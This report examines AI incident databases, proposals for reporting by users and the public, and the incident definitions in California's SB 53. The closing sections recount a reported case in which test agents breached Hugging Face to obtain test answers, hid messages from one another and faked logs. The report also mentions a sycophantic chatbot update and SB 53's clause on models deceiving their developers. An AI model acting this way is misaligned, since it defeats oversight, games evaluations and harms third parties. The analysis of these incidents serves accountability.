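# AI incident databases and the case for reporting by users and the public

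## How AI incident databases collect and record incidents

An AI incident database is a searchable collection of records about events in which an AI system allegedly caused or contributed to harm. Some also include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Each record is based on at least one source document, most often a press article, and usually names the system, its developer, the deployer that put it to use and whoever was harmed. Entries include fatal car crashes, faked celebrity endorsements and invented citations in court papers.

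Two of the four collections most relevant here rely on people to choose and write the entries. These are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), run by a separate independent project. The other two are largely automatic. One is a news monitor at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and the other is a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that re-analyses the AIID's records. None of the four can compel anyone to report incidents, as governments can. Most of the new laws require reports from the companies that build the models, while many researchers and civil society groups argue that users, affected people and journalists should have a channel too. How far the existing databases already provide one depends on their rules for evidence,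 which are much narrower than "anyone may submit" suggests.

### Models from aviation and software security

The first model for the AI Incident Database (AIID) is aviation. The database's paper *Defining an “AI Incident”* credits much of the growing safety of air travel to a shared archive of past failures. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, though better training and safety systems also contributed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's database combines flight-log data with the findings of expert investigators. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it counts as an accident if it burns a crew member.

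The AIID uses "incident" more broadly than aviation does, to cover both harm that happened and harm that nearly happened. It also has no equivalent of flight logs or crash investigators, and its editors work from information that is already public.

The second model for the AI Incident Database (AIID) is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a catalogue of software security flaws. Each flaw gets one identifier, so that vendors, researchers and governments can be sure they are discussing the same thing. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the AIID as inspired by the CVE programme, and the AIID's incident numbers serve the same purpose.

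### One submission to the AIID, step by step

According to the AI Incident Database (AIID), the compilers of its first entries searched Google for key words, opened promising links from the first three pages of results, and left out hypothetical or academic cases. Anyone may now submit an event, and the database's *About* page encourages people to do so even when they doubt that it qualifies. Submissions go into a public queue, where two editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, resolve them under the rules in their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026).

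The guide uses the example of an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed on 9 April 2026 in a US bankruptcy case, In re Prince Global Holdings Limited. The motion contained AI-generated legal errors. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the event as Incident 1558.

The form for this kind of submission starts with fields for a document's web address, title, author, publication date and complete text. It has no field for what the submitter personally saw. The AIID calls the document a "report", meaning a piece of evidence, and calls the editors' own short account of the event an "incident". As the basis for a new incident, editors prefer a primary public document such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company disclosure, followed by independent journalism, then specialised or local sources with facts that nobody else has. They rank first-hand social media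 posts last, and use one only when it is the sole direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it.

The editors then ask five questions. Is there a specific event? Can an AI system be identified, even if nobody knows the exact model? Did the system contribute to the harm, so that the outcome would probably have been different without it? Is there real harm, or a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the essential facts? The bankruptcy motion qualifies because the errors reached a court. If a lawyer had caught them in a private draft, Atherton and McGregor would normally treat them as a product error or an issue. Their threshold is fairly low, so a filing that someone later corrected can qualify, and so can an unjustified account suspension. But thousands of complaints about a chatbot being offline do not count as an incident unless the outage had a serious consequence.

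The next step is to match the new document against existing records. If the database already holds the event, the document is added to that record, and a later lawsuit, apology or regulator's inquiry does not create a second one. One incident can therefore have many reports, so a count of incidents and a count of reports measure different things. On the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page, for example, Incident 37, about an experimental Amazon hiring tool that allegedly ranked women lower, has 34 reports attached.

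For each new event, the editors write a title, a description of about 500 characters and a set of tags. They date the bankruptcy incident to the filing, not to the first news story. They pair specific tags with general ones (the firm's name with "law firms", the parties in this case with "parties to legal proceedings") so that researchers can find comparable cases. If nobody has disclosed which AI tool a firm used, the editors may not guess its developer from the firm's client list or from market share. Titles include words like "reportedly" where facts are uncertain. In Atherton's August list, the firm "reportedly" filed the flawed motion, but the model title in the October guide omits the word. The editors do not investigate or rule on the claims. Organisations involved in an incident can give their own account through a response form, which the AI Incident Database added to encourage self-reporting.

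Material that does not qualify as an incident may still enter the database as an *issue*, which is a potential harm that has not yet led to a qualifying event, such as a paper showing that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack. A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has a substantially similar cause and harm. The AIID calls a near miss a "near harm" and requires that something independent of the system prevented the injury. For example, a robot behaving dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power is a near harm, but a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down usually is not, because the safeguard worked as designed.

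The AI Incident Database accepts open submissions, but most of its incidents come from one editor, Atherton. By July 2026 it had credited Atherton with 902 new incidents and all anonymous submitters together with 156. Atherton accounted for more than half of all the incident numbers issued by the end of that month, so one editor's research choices visibly affect what the database contains. For example, when manipulated videos appeared around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press, working backwards in time. As a result, the 148 entries added that summer include a dense cluster from Kosovo. Atherton warns against treating this cluster as a measure of how often such incidents happen there.

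### Events that do not fit a record

Paeth and colleagues reviewed the more than 750 incidents that the AIID held in 2024 to find those that were hard to record using its method. One difficulty was dating incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Outsiders cannot say exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm has no clear end, since many children went into foster care. It is also unclear whether to count the scandal as one incident or as one for each family, though the AIID records it as a single entry, Incident 101. For incidents with unclear dates, the 2026 guide ranks which date to use, from the day of the event down to the source's publication date as a last resort.

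Repeated, similar failures are also hard to record. Several entries concern crashes of the same car models, often without enough technical detail to tell one crash from another, while a single entry covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Chatbots make the problem worse because they have millions of users, so even a small rate of false answers can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. The AIID introduced the "variant" label for repeated failures. It helps when the system is known, but the current guide advises against using it when the system in either event is unknown, and press reports often don't identify the system.

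Some harms are hard to see in any one person. Incident 348 records an allegation that YouTube disproportionately recommended content about election fraud to users who already doubted the result. The harm to any individual viewer is debatable, but the effect on public debate might be serious. In 2024 the editors chose to include such cases. The October 2026 guide looks stricter, since it classifies a study that finds a pattern without identifiable events as an issue rather than an incident.

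The last difficulty is missing facts, and it bears most directly on who should report. The AIID's editors depend on press articles, legal allegations and public disclosures, which seldom describe a system's design or count everyone it affected. Developers and deployers know more, but Paeth and colleagues point out that they don't know everything either, because a customer may have adapted the model, and logs may be incomplete, corrupted or destroyed. Sometimes nobody can determine whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. On this view, even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. An archive can, however, label its uncertainty. Annotators using the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, one of the classification schemes that outside researchers apply to AIID records, mark each technical cause as either known or potential.

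### AIAAIC and its vocabulary for the public

According to the OECD's catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*, AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private, professional project on the reputational risks of AI. It has since become an open public-interest resource, independent of government and industry. Its scope still reflects its original purpose, covering controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. AIAAIC is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash, according to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. A public outcry over an undisclosed scoring system could therefore enter AIAAIC before anyone had shown that the system hurt a particular person, whereas the AIID's editors would first want a documented consequence.

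The project has also tried to give ordinary people a vocabulary for describing the harms they experience. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, argue that earlier classifications mostly serve policymakers and practitioners. They see this as one reason the public often fails to report harm, while companies have little incentive to disclose it. More than 25 volunteers, recruited through an open call, began work in June 2023. They surveyed about 50 people on how they used the repository, consulted outside experts and then tested draft categories by labelling real entries in a purpose-built annotation tool. Each week, the group revised the definitions where two volunteers had labelled the same case differently. The resulting taxonomy has nine top-level categories and 69 sub-categories, covering documented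 harms and near-term risks.

### Two automated trackers

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily pipeline that selects entries without an editor. It starts with Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, filters out AI-related clusters that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common article label overrides the cluster's label. Another model writes the title, summary and harm details from three articles in different outlets. To catch duplicates, the pipeline retrieves the ten most similar existing summaries, and a model checks whether any of them describes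 the same event.

This finds far more than two human editors could, including local stories in many languages and countries. It also includes material that the AIID presumptively excludes, such as forecasts without an event. On 2 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* logged as a hazard a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI could lead to human extinction. The OECD pipeline also stops adding articles to an entry after four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate event. A crash and a lawsuit filed over it months later could therefore appear as two events in the monitor, whereas the AIID would attach the lawsuit to the original record.

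The MIT tracker classifies incidents already in the AIID rather than searching for new ones. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), large language models read the AIID's reports and classify them along five taxonomies. Earlier pages of the *AI Incident Tracker* show the type of risk, a severity score for each of ten categories of harm and a rating of how reliable the analysis is. The severity scale, which the group adapted from work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Because no person reviews each label, the group ran a pilot in 2026 that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Better labels would not change which events the tracker covers, because they all come from the AIID, including the Kosovo cluster.

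### First-hand reports and submitted articles

AI incident databases can receive both first-hand reports and submitted articles through a page marked "submit", but they treat the two very differently. A first-hand report comes from someone who used the system or was affected by it, while a submitted article is a link sent in by a member of the public, usually to a journalist's work.

| Collection | Latest size | First-hand report with no press coverage? |
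|---|---|---|
| AIID | Highest incident number 1828 in mid-November 2026 (AI Incident Database) | Yes, if the account is already public at a web address |
| AIAAIC | More than 1,500 incidents and issues in 2024 (Abercrombie and colleagues) | Not on its own; the form requires links to published coverage or analysis |
| OECD monitor | About 19,565 incidents and hazards on 3 December 2026 (OECD) | No; entries come only from news outlets |
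| MIT tracker | Draws on the AIID's records | Only by way of the AIID |

These sizes are not comparable because the OECD total includes warnings as well as harms, while the AIID figure is the highest incident number issued. That number can exceed the count of current records because editors remove duplicates.

The AIID's rule allowed it to create Incident 1828 from an account that Epoch AI, a research organisation, published on its own website. The account described AI agents that had attempted exploits against the site and impersonated its staff during a safety test by another firm, Trajectory Labs. Two other entries from the same week are based on a Japanese city's notice about an autonomous bus that hit a stone wall and a New York medical centre's notice to patients about their data. All three accounts came from institutions with websites and some standing. An individual can post an account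 publicly and submit the link, but the AIID puts it in its lowest class of source, and anyone who needs to keep the matter private has no link to submit.

AIAAIC promises to handle reports in strict confidence, but its form requires a real name and an email address as well as links. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page directs people with a new report to the AIID's form. In December 2026, the OECD was still developing an open submission process to run alongside its news feed.

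## The case for reports from users, affected people and journalists

Supporters of public reporting want people who use an AI system, are affected by it or investigate it to be able to report an incident without waiting for a company to disclose it or a newspaper to cover it. They generally see these reports as a supplement to company reporting.

### A right to report and a duty to report

A duty to report binds a particular party, who may face a penalty for not reporting, whereas a right to report only means that people have a channel they may use. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), mandatory reporting rules in most industries apply to businesses, while users and the public may report but don't have to.

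Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, combine the two. Their scheme, published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has three channels:

- **Mandatory reporting:** AI providers and operators, roughly the developers and deployers, must report specified incidents to an independent outside body.
- **Voluntary reporting:** the same organisations may report events that the rules don't cover.
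- **Citizen reporting:** the public, journalists and watchdog groups may report harms they have experienced or found.

Dixon and Frase drew on other industries to explain why no single channel is enough. Voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents, partly, they argue, because organisations had little incentive to report. A mandatory system captures only the events its rules define, so it can miss new kinds of harm that appear once people use a product. Dixon and Frase count the AIID and AIAAIC as citizen reporting, though a channel for first-hand reports would go further than either database. They call citizen reporting invaluable but insufficient by itself, even though Frase sits on the board of the organisation that runs the AIID.

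Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposes voluntary reporting. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto (2025) asks Congress for a voluntary national reporting hub. The group's *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists AI Legislation Policy Sprint* describes a system in which developers, deployers and other stakeholders could report both harms and hazards likely to cause harm. If experience in healthcare is a guide, such a hub would miss many of the incidents that companies would rather not disclose.

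### Why companies might stay silent

To illustrate the incentive problem, Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a lab that discovers a dangerous capability or a security hole in its own model. The lab could disclose this publicly, tell the government in confidence, or quietly patch the model before release. A quiet patch attracts the least attention, and nobody outside the lab learns from it.

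The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why reports from victims matter. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to hide anything, but the public first heard of the breach from the victim. Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect an intrusion and publish a notice, but most people harmed by AI can do neither.

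Companies that invite outsiders to report flaws can still keep the findings from the public. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US advocacy group founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, studied whether bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its products, could help to expose algorithmic harm. The group's researchers found that companies typically have the right to withhold reports, and that the platforms running the bounties tend to favour the companies when deciding whether to release one. They called for fair pay, recruitment beyond computer science and better protection for outside researchers. They also warned that bounties achieve little unless a company has the capacity to assess the reports and act on them.

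### Harms outside the developer's view

Even a developer willing to report incidents can't report those it doesn't detect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers monitor their systems with automatic filters that screen inputs and outputs, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and software that periodically reviews the logs. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure doesn't show how many of those people were members of the public, so it is better evidence of gaps in automation than of the value of public reports. Sidhu and colleagues argue that detecting some harms, especially diffuse ones, depends entirely on the people affected.

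*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained online that it had become sycophantic, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem beforehand, and it reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think the complaints succeeded partly because the problem affected almost everyone and made for funny posts. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to follow long conversations with ChatGPT. National publications covered these cases, but no comparably quick public fix followed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this problem was also harder to solve than the sycophancy, which OpenAI could undo by restoring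 an earlier version.

*Aggregated individual reporting* is a proposed alternative to relying on viral posts. People affected by one particular system report their experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. A hospital could collect clinicians' notes on a tool that drafts records of appointments, and discover that it often makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. A nonprofit could collect complaints from a bank's loan applicants and test whether one group reports harm unusually often. No single applicant could see that pattern, and the AIID isn't designed to find it because it focuses on specific events.

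Opening a reporting channel would remove only some of the obstacles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's scope. The losses compound, so if each filter let through half the cases that reached it (an invented figure), fewer than 2% would enter the database. Sudden, dramatic harms to well-resourced, vocal, English-speaking victims are the most likely to get through.

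A public channel mainly helps people report incidents, but recognising that AI was involved can be just as hard. The Algorithmic Justice League gives the example of a teacher who loses a job after a low rating from an automated assessment tool. The teacher would struggle to find out that the algorithm was biased, let alone prove it. Journalists and researchers can help by comparing many people's cases and looking for documents that one person is unlikely to obtain.

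### Open models, agents and the deployment chain

A developer sees the least when other people run its model. Matias and Zhang (2026) make this argument in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* about New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models. The act requires a state office to set up a reporting mechanism for developers and members of the public, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Matias and Zhang object that the act defines its subject too narrowly, by the money and computing power used to train a model.

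Those thresholds are a poor guide to the risk from an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Matias and Zhang propose assessing an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting it operates in. A cheap model with access to a company's payment system could do more damage than an expensive one that only answers questions. They note that people had published and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

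Open-weight models are even harder for a developer to monitor, because anyone can download one and run it on their own hardware, where the developer has no routine access to the logs. The business that adapts the model, the one that deploys it or the person it harms may be the only one to notice a failure. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain. They cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. In a real outbreak, the owners of infected machines would probably notice before the model's developer did. In their summary of the memo, Matias and Zhang don't specify who in the chain should have a duty to report and who should only have a right to. Dixon and Frase are more explicit that operators should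 have a duty to report.

Allowing more people to report won't produce more reports if they each have a reason to keep quiet. Matias and Zhang say the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose infrastructure to make reporting easier, and call for common standards for reporting and analysing incidents. A small firm using an open model may have to work out whether an event qualifies, whom to tell and what evidence to include, all for little benefit to itself. A simple shared system would reduce that work, though not the risk of a lawsuit or bad publicity. Investigating incidents can also be difficult because reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, can give models an incentive to mislead the people examining them.

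### Who decides what counts as harm, and who puts it right

Another argument for public reporting is about legitimacy more than detection. Dai and colleagues base it on the "consent of the governed", the democratic principle that people must be able to object to those in power continually, not just at elections. They say most research on "democratic" AI involves collecting the public's views while a system is in development. They want people to be able to raise problems collectively after its release and influence what happens next. The analogy with government is loose for a chatbot that people can stop using, but stronger for loan applicants and benefits claimants, who have no say in which algorithm an institution uses.

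A company that designs a reporting form also decides which complaints the form can record. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) describes a workshop in which queer participants critiqued and redesigned bias bounties, which reward people for finding discriminatory behaviour in AI systems. The participants questioned who owned the bounties, whose incentives they served and whether they worked. The researchers concluded that communities should own them. Dixon and Frase also want groups disproportionately affected by biased systems to help design any channel for citizen reports. In *EU opens consultation on AI incident reporting rules* (2025), the civil society project CADE urged such groups to take part in the European Commission's autumn 2025 consultation on its rules for serious AI incidents, so that the duties would also address transparency and accountability.

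Someone who has just suffered harm may need help more than they need to add to a database. The Algorithmic Justice League made this central to its Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH) project, which grew out of its work on bounties. One of its examples is a tenant locked out of their home by facial recognition software that performs poorly on Black faces. The project set out to build and test ways of sending each report to someone who could act on it, such as a journalist, lawyer, community organiser or technologist. The group also promises to reply to reports made through its own harm-reporting form within 48 hours on weekdays and 72 at weekends. Pooled reports could strengthen later claims too, since a company can dismiss one complaint as an anomaly more easily than a documented pattern.

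### FLARE-AI's audit and single form

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and other researchers called for better ways for outsiders to disclose flaws in AI systems. Dai and colleagues describe that work as a legal and policy overview that classifies existing disclosure methods and provides a sample reporting process. The term *flaw* is broader than *incident* and includes any condition or behaviour that allows an AI system to violate a safety or security policy, even if nobody has yet been harmed.

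*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed this with an audit of 12 reporting systems and a design for a common form. The systems belonged to AI developers, security organisations and databases, including the AIID and AIAAIC. Only three allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's security form, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and the AIID. Nine offered a route to public disclosure. The forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's bug bounty form to 53 on one from the research organisation MITRE. OpenAI's separate form for general users offered no anonymity, no route to public disclosure and no process for sharing reports with other organisations. Researchers who found a flaw affecting several companies' models often had to complete a different form for each company.

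The FLARE-AI form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the person answers yes to the last question, the form stops the submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, though a detailed report can use up to 30. The form asks separately about severity for individuals and for society.

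At the end, the reporter can download the report without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. One submission could reach several developers and an incident database in a format their software can process. It wouldn't fulfil a company's legal duty, because the system doesn't prepare reports for regulators.

The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Security researchers among them also used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They found some terms ambiguous, needed an "unknown" option for details they couldn't identify, and wanted space to explain uploaded files. The designers fixed these problems. But security researchers are a poor substitute for patients or rejected job applicants, and the paper describes no trial with such users. It leaves the question of whether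 the form increases reporting to future research. Sidhu and colleagues likewise found little work on helping members of the public without technical knowledge to report.

### Safeguards against false reports, retaliation and loss of privacy

An open channel will attract mistaken and malicious reports. Dai and colleagues compare the danger to "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a website with hostile reviews. They suggest verifying a sample of reports, estimating how readily different groups complain, and requiring a pattern before taking action. In their loan example, a statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm. Pooling reports works well against isolated mistakes, but a coordinated campaign can produce the pattern the system looks for. The system therefore also needs checks on individual cases. Matias and Zhang's proposed rules on documenting conflicts of interest could help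 identify reports from competitors or paid campaigners.

People who risk retaliation for reporting need different protections. Longpre and colleagues made contact details optional in FLARE-AI, but tell people filing reports that leaving them out makes follow-up and verification harder. They also support "safe harbour" rules, which shield researchers from legal action when they investigate and disclose flaws in good faith. Those rules would do less for an employee who fears dismissal for reporting an employer's hiring software. Anonymity offers that employee some protection, unless the details of the case reveal who filed the report.

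Privacy is hardest to protect when the best evidence is a private conversation. Someone reporting dangerous medical advice from a chatbot may have to hand over the exchange, including the symptoms that prompted it. FLARE-AI is designed not to store reports centrally by default. When reports are shared, its designers plan to replace the reporter's identity with a scrambled code, scan free text for personal details and give databases less information than developers receive. Even then, removing the name may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data.

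## Reporting by developers and the public channel in California's SB 53

When a chatbot gives bad advice, its developer already has the private conversation that a user would have to hand over to report it. The developer also knows which model gave the advice and what its own tests of that model found. Most of the new laws therefore require developers to report. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and also lets members of the public report there. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

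### Why lawmakers start with developers

The best argument for putting developers' reports first is probably that developers have access to the logs. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the breach of its systems on its own. Its engineers could see what the attacker did to their servers, but only OpenAI could see which models had done it, what task it had set them and which safeguards it had switched off. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, because they have much of the technical expertise, and on government bodies to check their claims.

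A legal duty to report also has to fall on someone who can be held to it. The state can identify the few companies that train the largest models, set them a deadline and sue them for missing it, but it can't sensibly penalise a chatbot user for failing to notice a dangerous answer.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of researchers wrote at Newsom's request, has a chapter on adverse event reporting. It argues that governments need to find out what happens after a model's release, because even the best safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. The report recommends the same mix for AI that most industries already use, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also suggests that existing regulators could act on some of the risks that such a system uncovered, without new powers specific to AI.

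Supporters of confidential reporting expect a company to describe its failures more frankly if competitors, attackers and claimants' lawyers can't read the report. A public account of how a model escaped its test environment might also help someone repeat the escape. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, stresses getting timely information to "the right sets of actors". GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from a research nonprofit, goes further and recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. But outsiders can't tell whether a confidential report was frank, or whether the company filed one at all.

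Finally, a high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable. Popular chatbots make so many small mistakes that an office required to read about all of them would have little time for the dangerous ones. The Carnegie report lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. But a threshold based on severe harm also excludes most near misses, which can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

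### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 covers *frontier models*, which the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents. A *large* frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, has further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

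A critical safety incident is any one of four events:

- **Tampering or theft:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a frontier model gets out of control and causes death or bodily injury.
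- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The second and fourth events depend on the definition of a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: (1) giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) evading the control of its developer or user; or (3) acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

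These conditions leave out some events that many people would consider serious. Stealing a frontier model's weights, for example, isn't a critical safety incident in itself, and becomes one under the first heading only if somebody is hurt as a result. San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents before sending the bill to Newsom. Critics whose views CalMatters (2025) summarised objected more broadly, pointing out that the definition of catastrophic risk omits disinformation, racism and sexism, and that the law doesn't apply to systems governments use to profile people or to assign scores that can lead to them losing services.

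### From the form to the annual summary

SB 53 gives developers and the public one definition and one set of required details, but different obligations.

| | Frontier developer | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Compulsory | Optional |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| Penalty for not reporting | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | None |
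| Review by Cal OES | Cal OES "shall review" the report | Cal OES "may review" the report |
| Public records requests | Report is exempt | Report is exempt |

Developers send the 24-hour notice to whichever authority suits the incident, which could be the police rather than Cal OES. They can amend a report as they learn more. The law encourages but doesn't require them to report incidents involving less powerful models.

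The form must cover four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A developer should be able to provide all four, but a member of the public has to make something close to a legal argument that the event qualifies, and may have no way of knowing whether internal use was involved. Cal OES could also ask for the model's name, the number of people hurt and supporting evidence, but these aren't required items.

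Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, online by May 2026, links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The page gives no figures for reports from either group. The first official figures should appear in the annual summary that Cal OES must send to the legislature and the governor starting on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed that deadline but no filed summary.

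Even the summary may reveal little about the public channel. It must contain anonymised, combined information about the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, but Cal OES doesn't have to review reports from the public, and SB 53 doesn't require it to count the ones it leaves unread. The law also doesn't require separate totals for developers and the public. A low number could mean that few people reported anything, that few of the reported events qualified or that Cal OES reviewed few of the reports.

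Cal OES and the state attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 does not entitle the person who filed the report to a reply, but that person can still publish the account elsewhere, including at a web address that an incident database could use.

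### A wrongful arrest checked against the definition

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for theft after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shop's security footage. They held him for about 30 hours. The AI Incident Database records the case. Someone arrested this way in California today could open the Cal OES form, but the case wouldn't qualify.

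The first obstacle is the type of software. A facial recognition system compares faces, so it isn't the general-purpose kind of model that SB 53 covers. But even if the police had asked a frontier model to compare the two pictures, the arrest would fail each part of the definition:

- **Tampering or theft:** nobody interfered with the model's weights.
- **Catastrophe:** one man's detention is far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Wrongful detention isn't one of the listed crimes, and police officers, not the model, made the arrest.
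- **Loss of control:** the model did the task the police gave it, though badly, and detention alone isn't bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a mistaken match isn't an attempt to deceive the developer.

A hundred similar arrests wouldn't change the result, because the law counts deaths and serious injuries from a single incident. The police department, as the deployer, would have no duty to report under SB 53 either. The man and the officers may know more about the harm than anyone at the software company, but none of them could truthfully fill in the item on why the event qualifies.

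### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in came much closer to meeting the definition. According to KQED, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models could not reach the internet directly, but they had access to an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. By OpenAI's account, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in with the help of stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

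METR, a research nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that some agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

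Most of the definition supports Snow's conclusion. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but there were no reports of death, injury or damage close to $1 billion. The deception clause is more debatable, because faking activity logs looks like a deceptive way to subvert a developer's monitoring. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, which isn't obviously the same as provoking models to deceive their own developer. If the exclusion doesn't apply, whether the incident had to be reported depends on whether the faked logs demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and the company that would have to file the report decides first.

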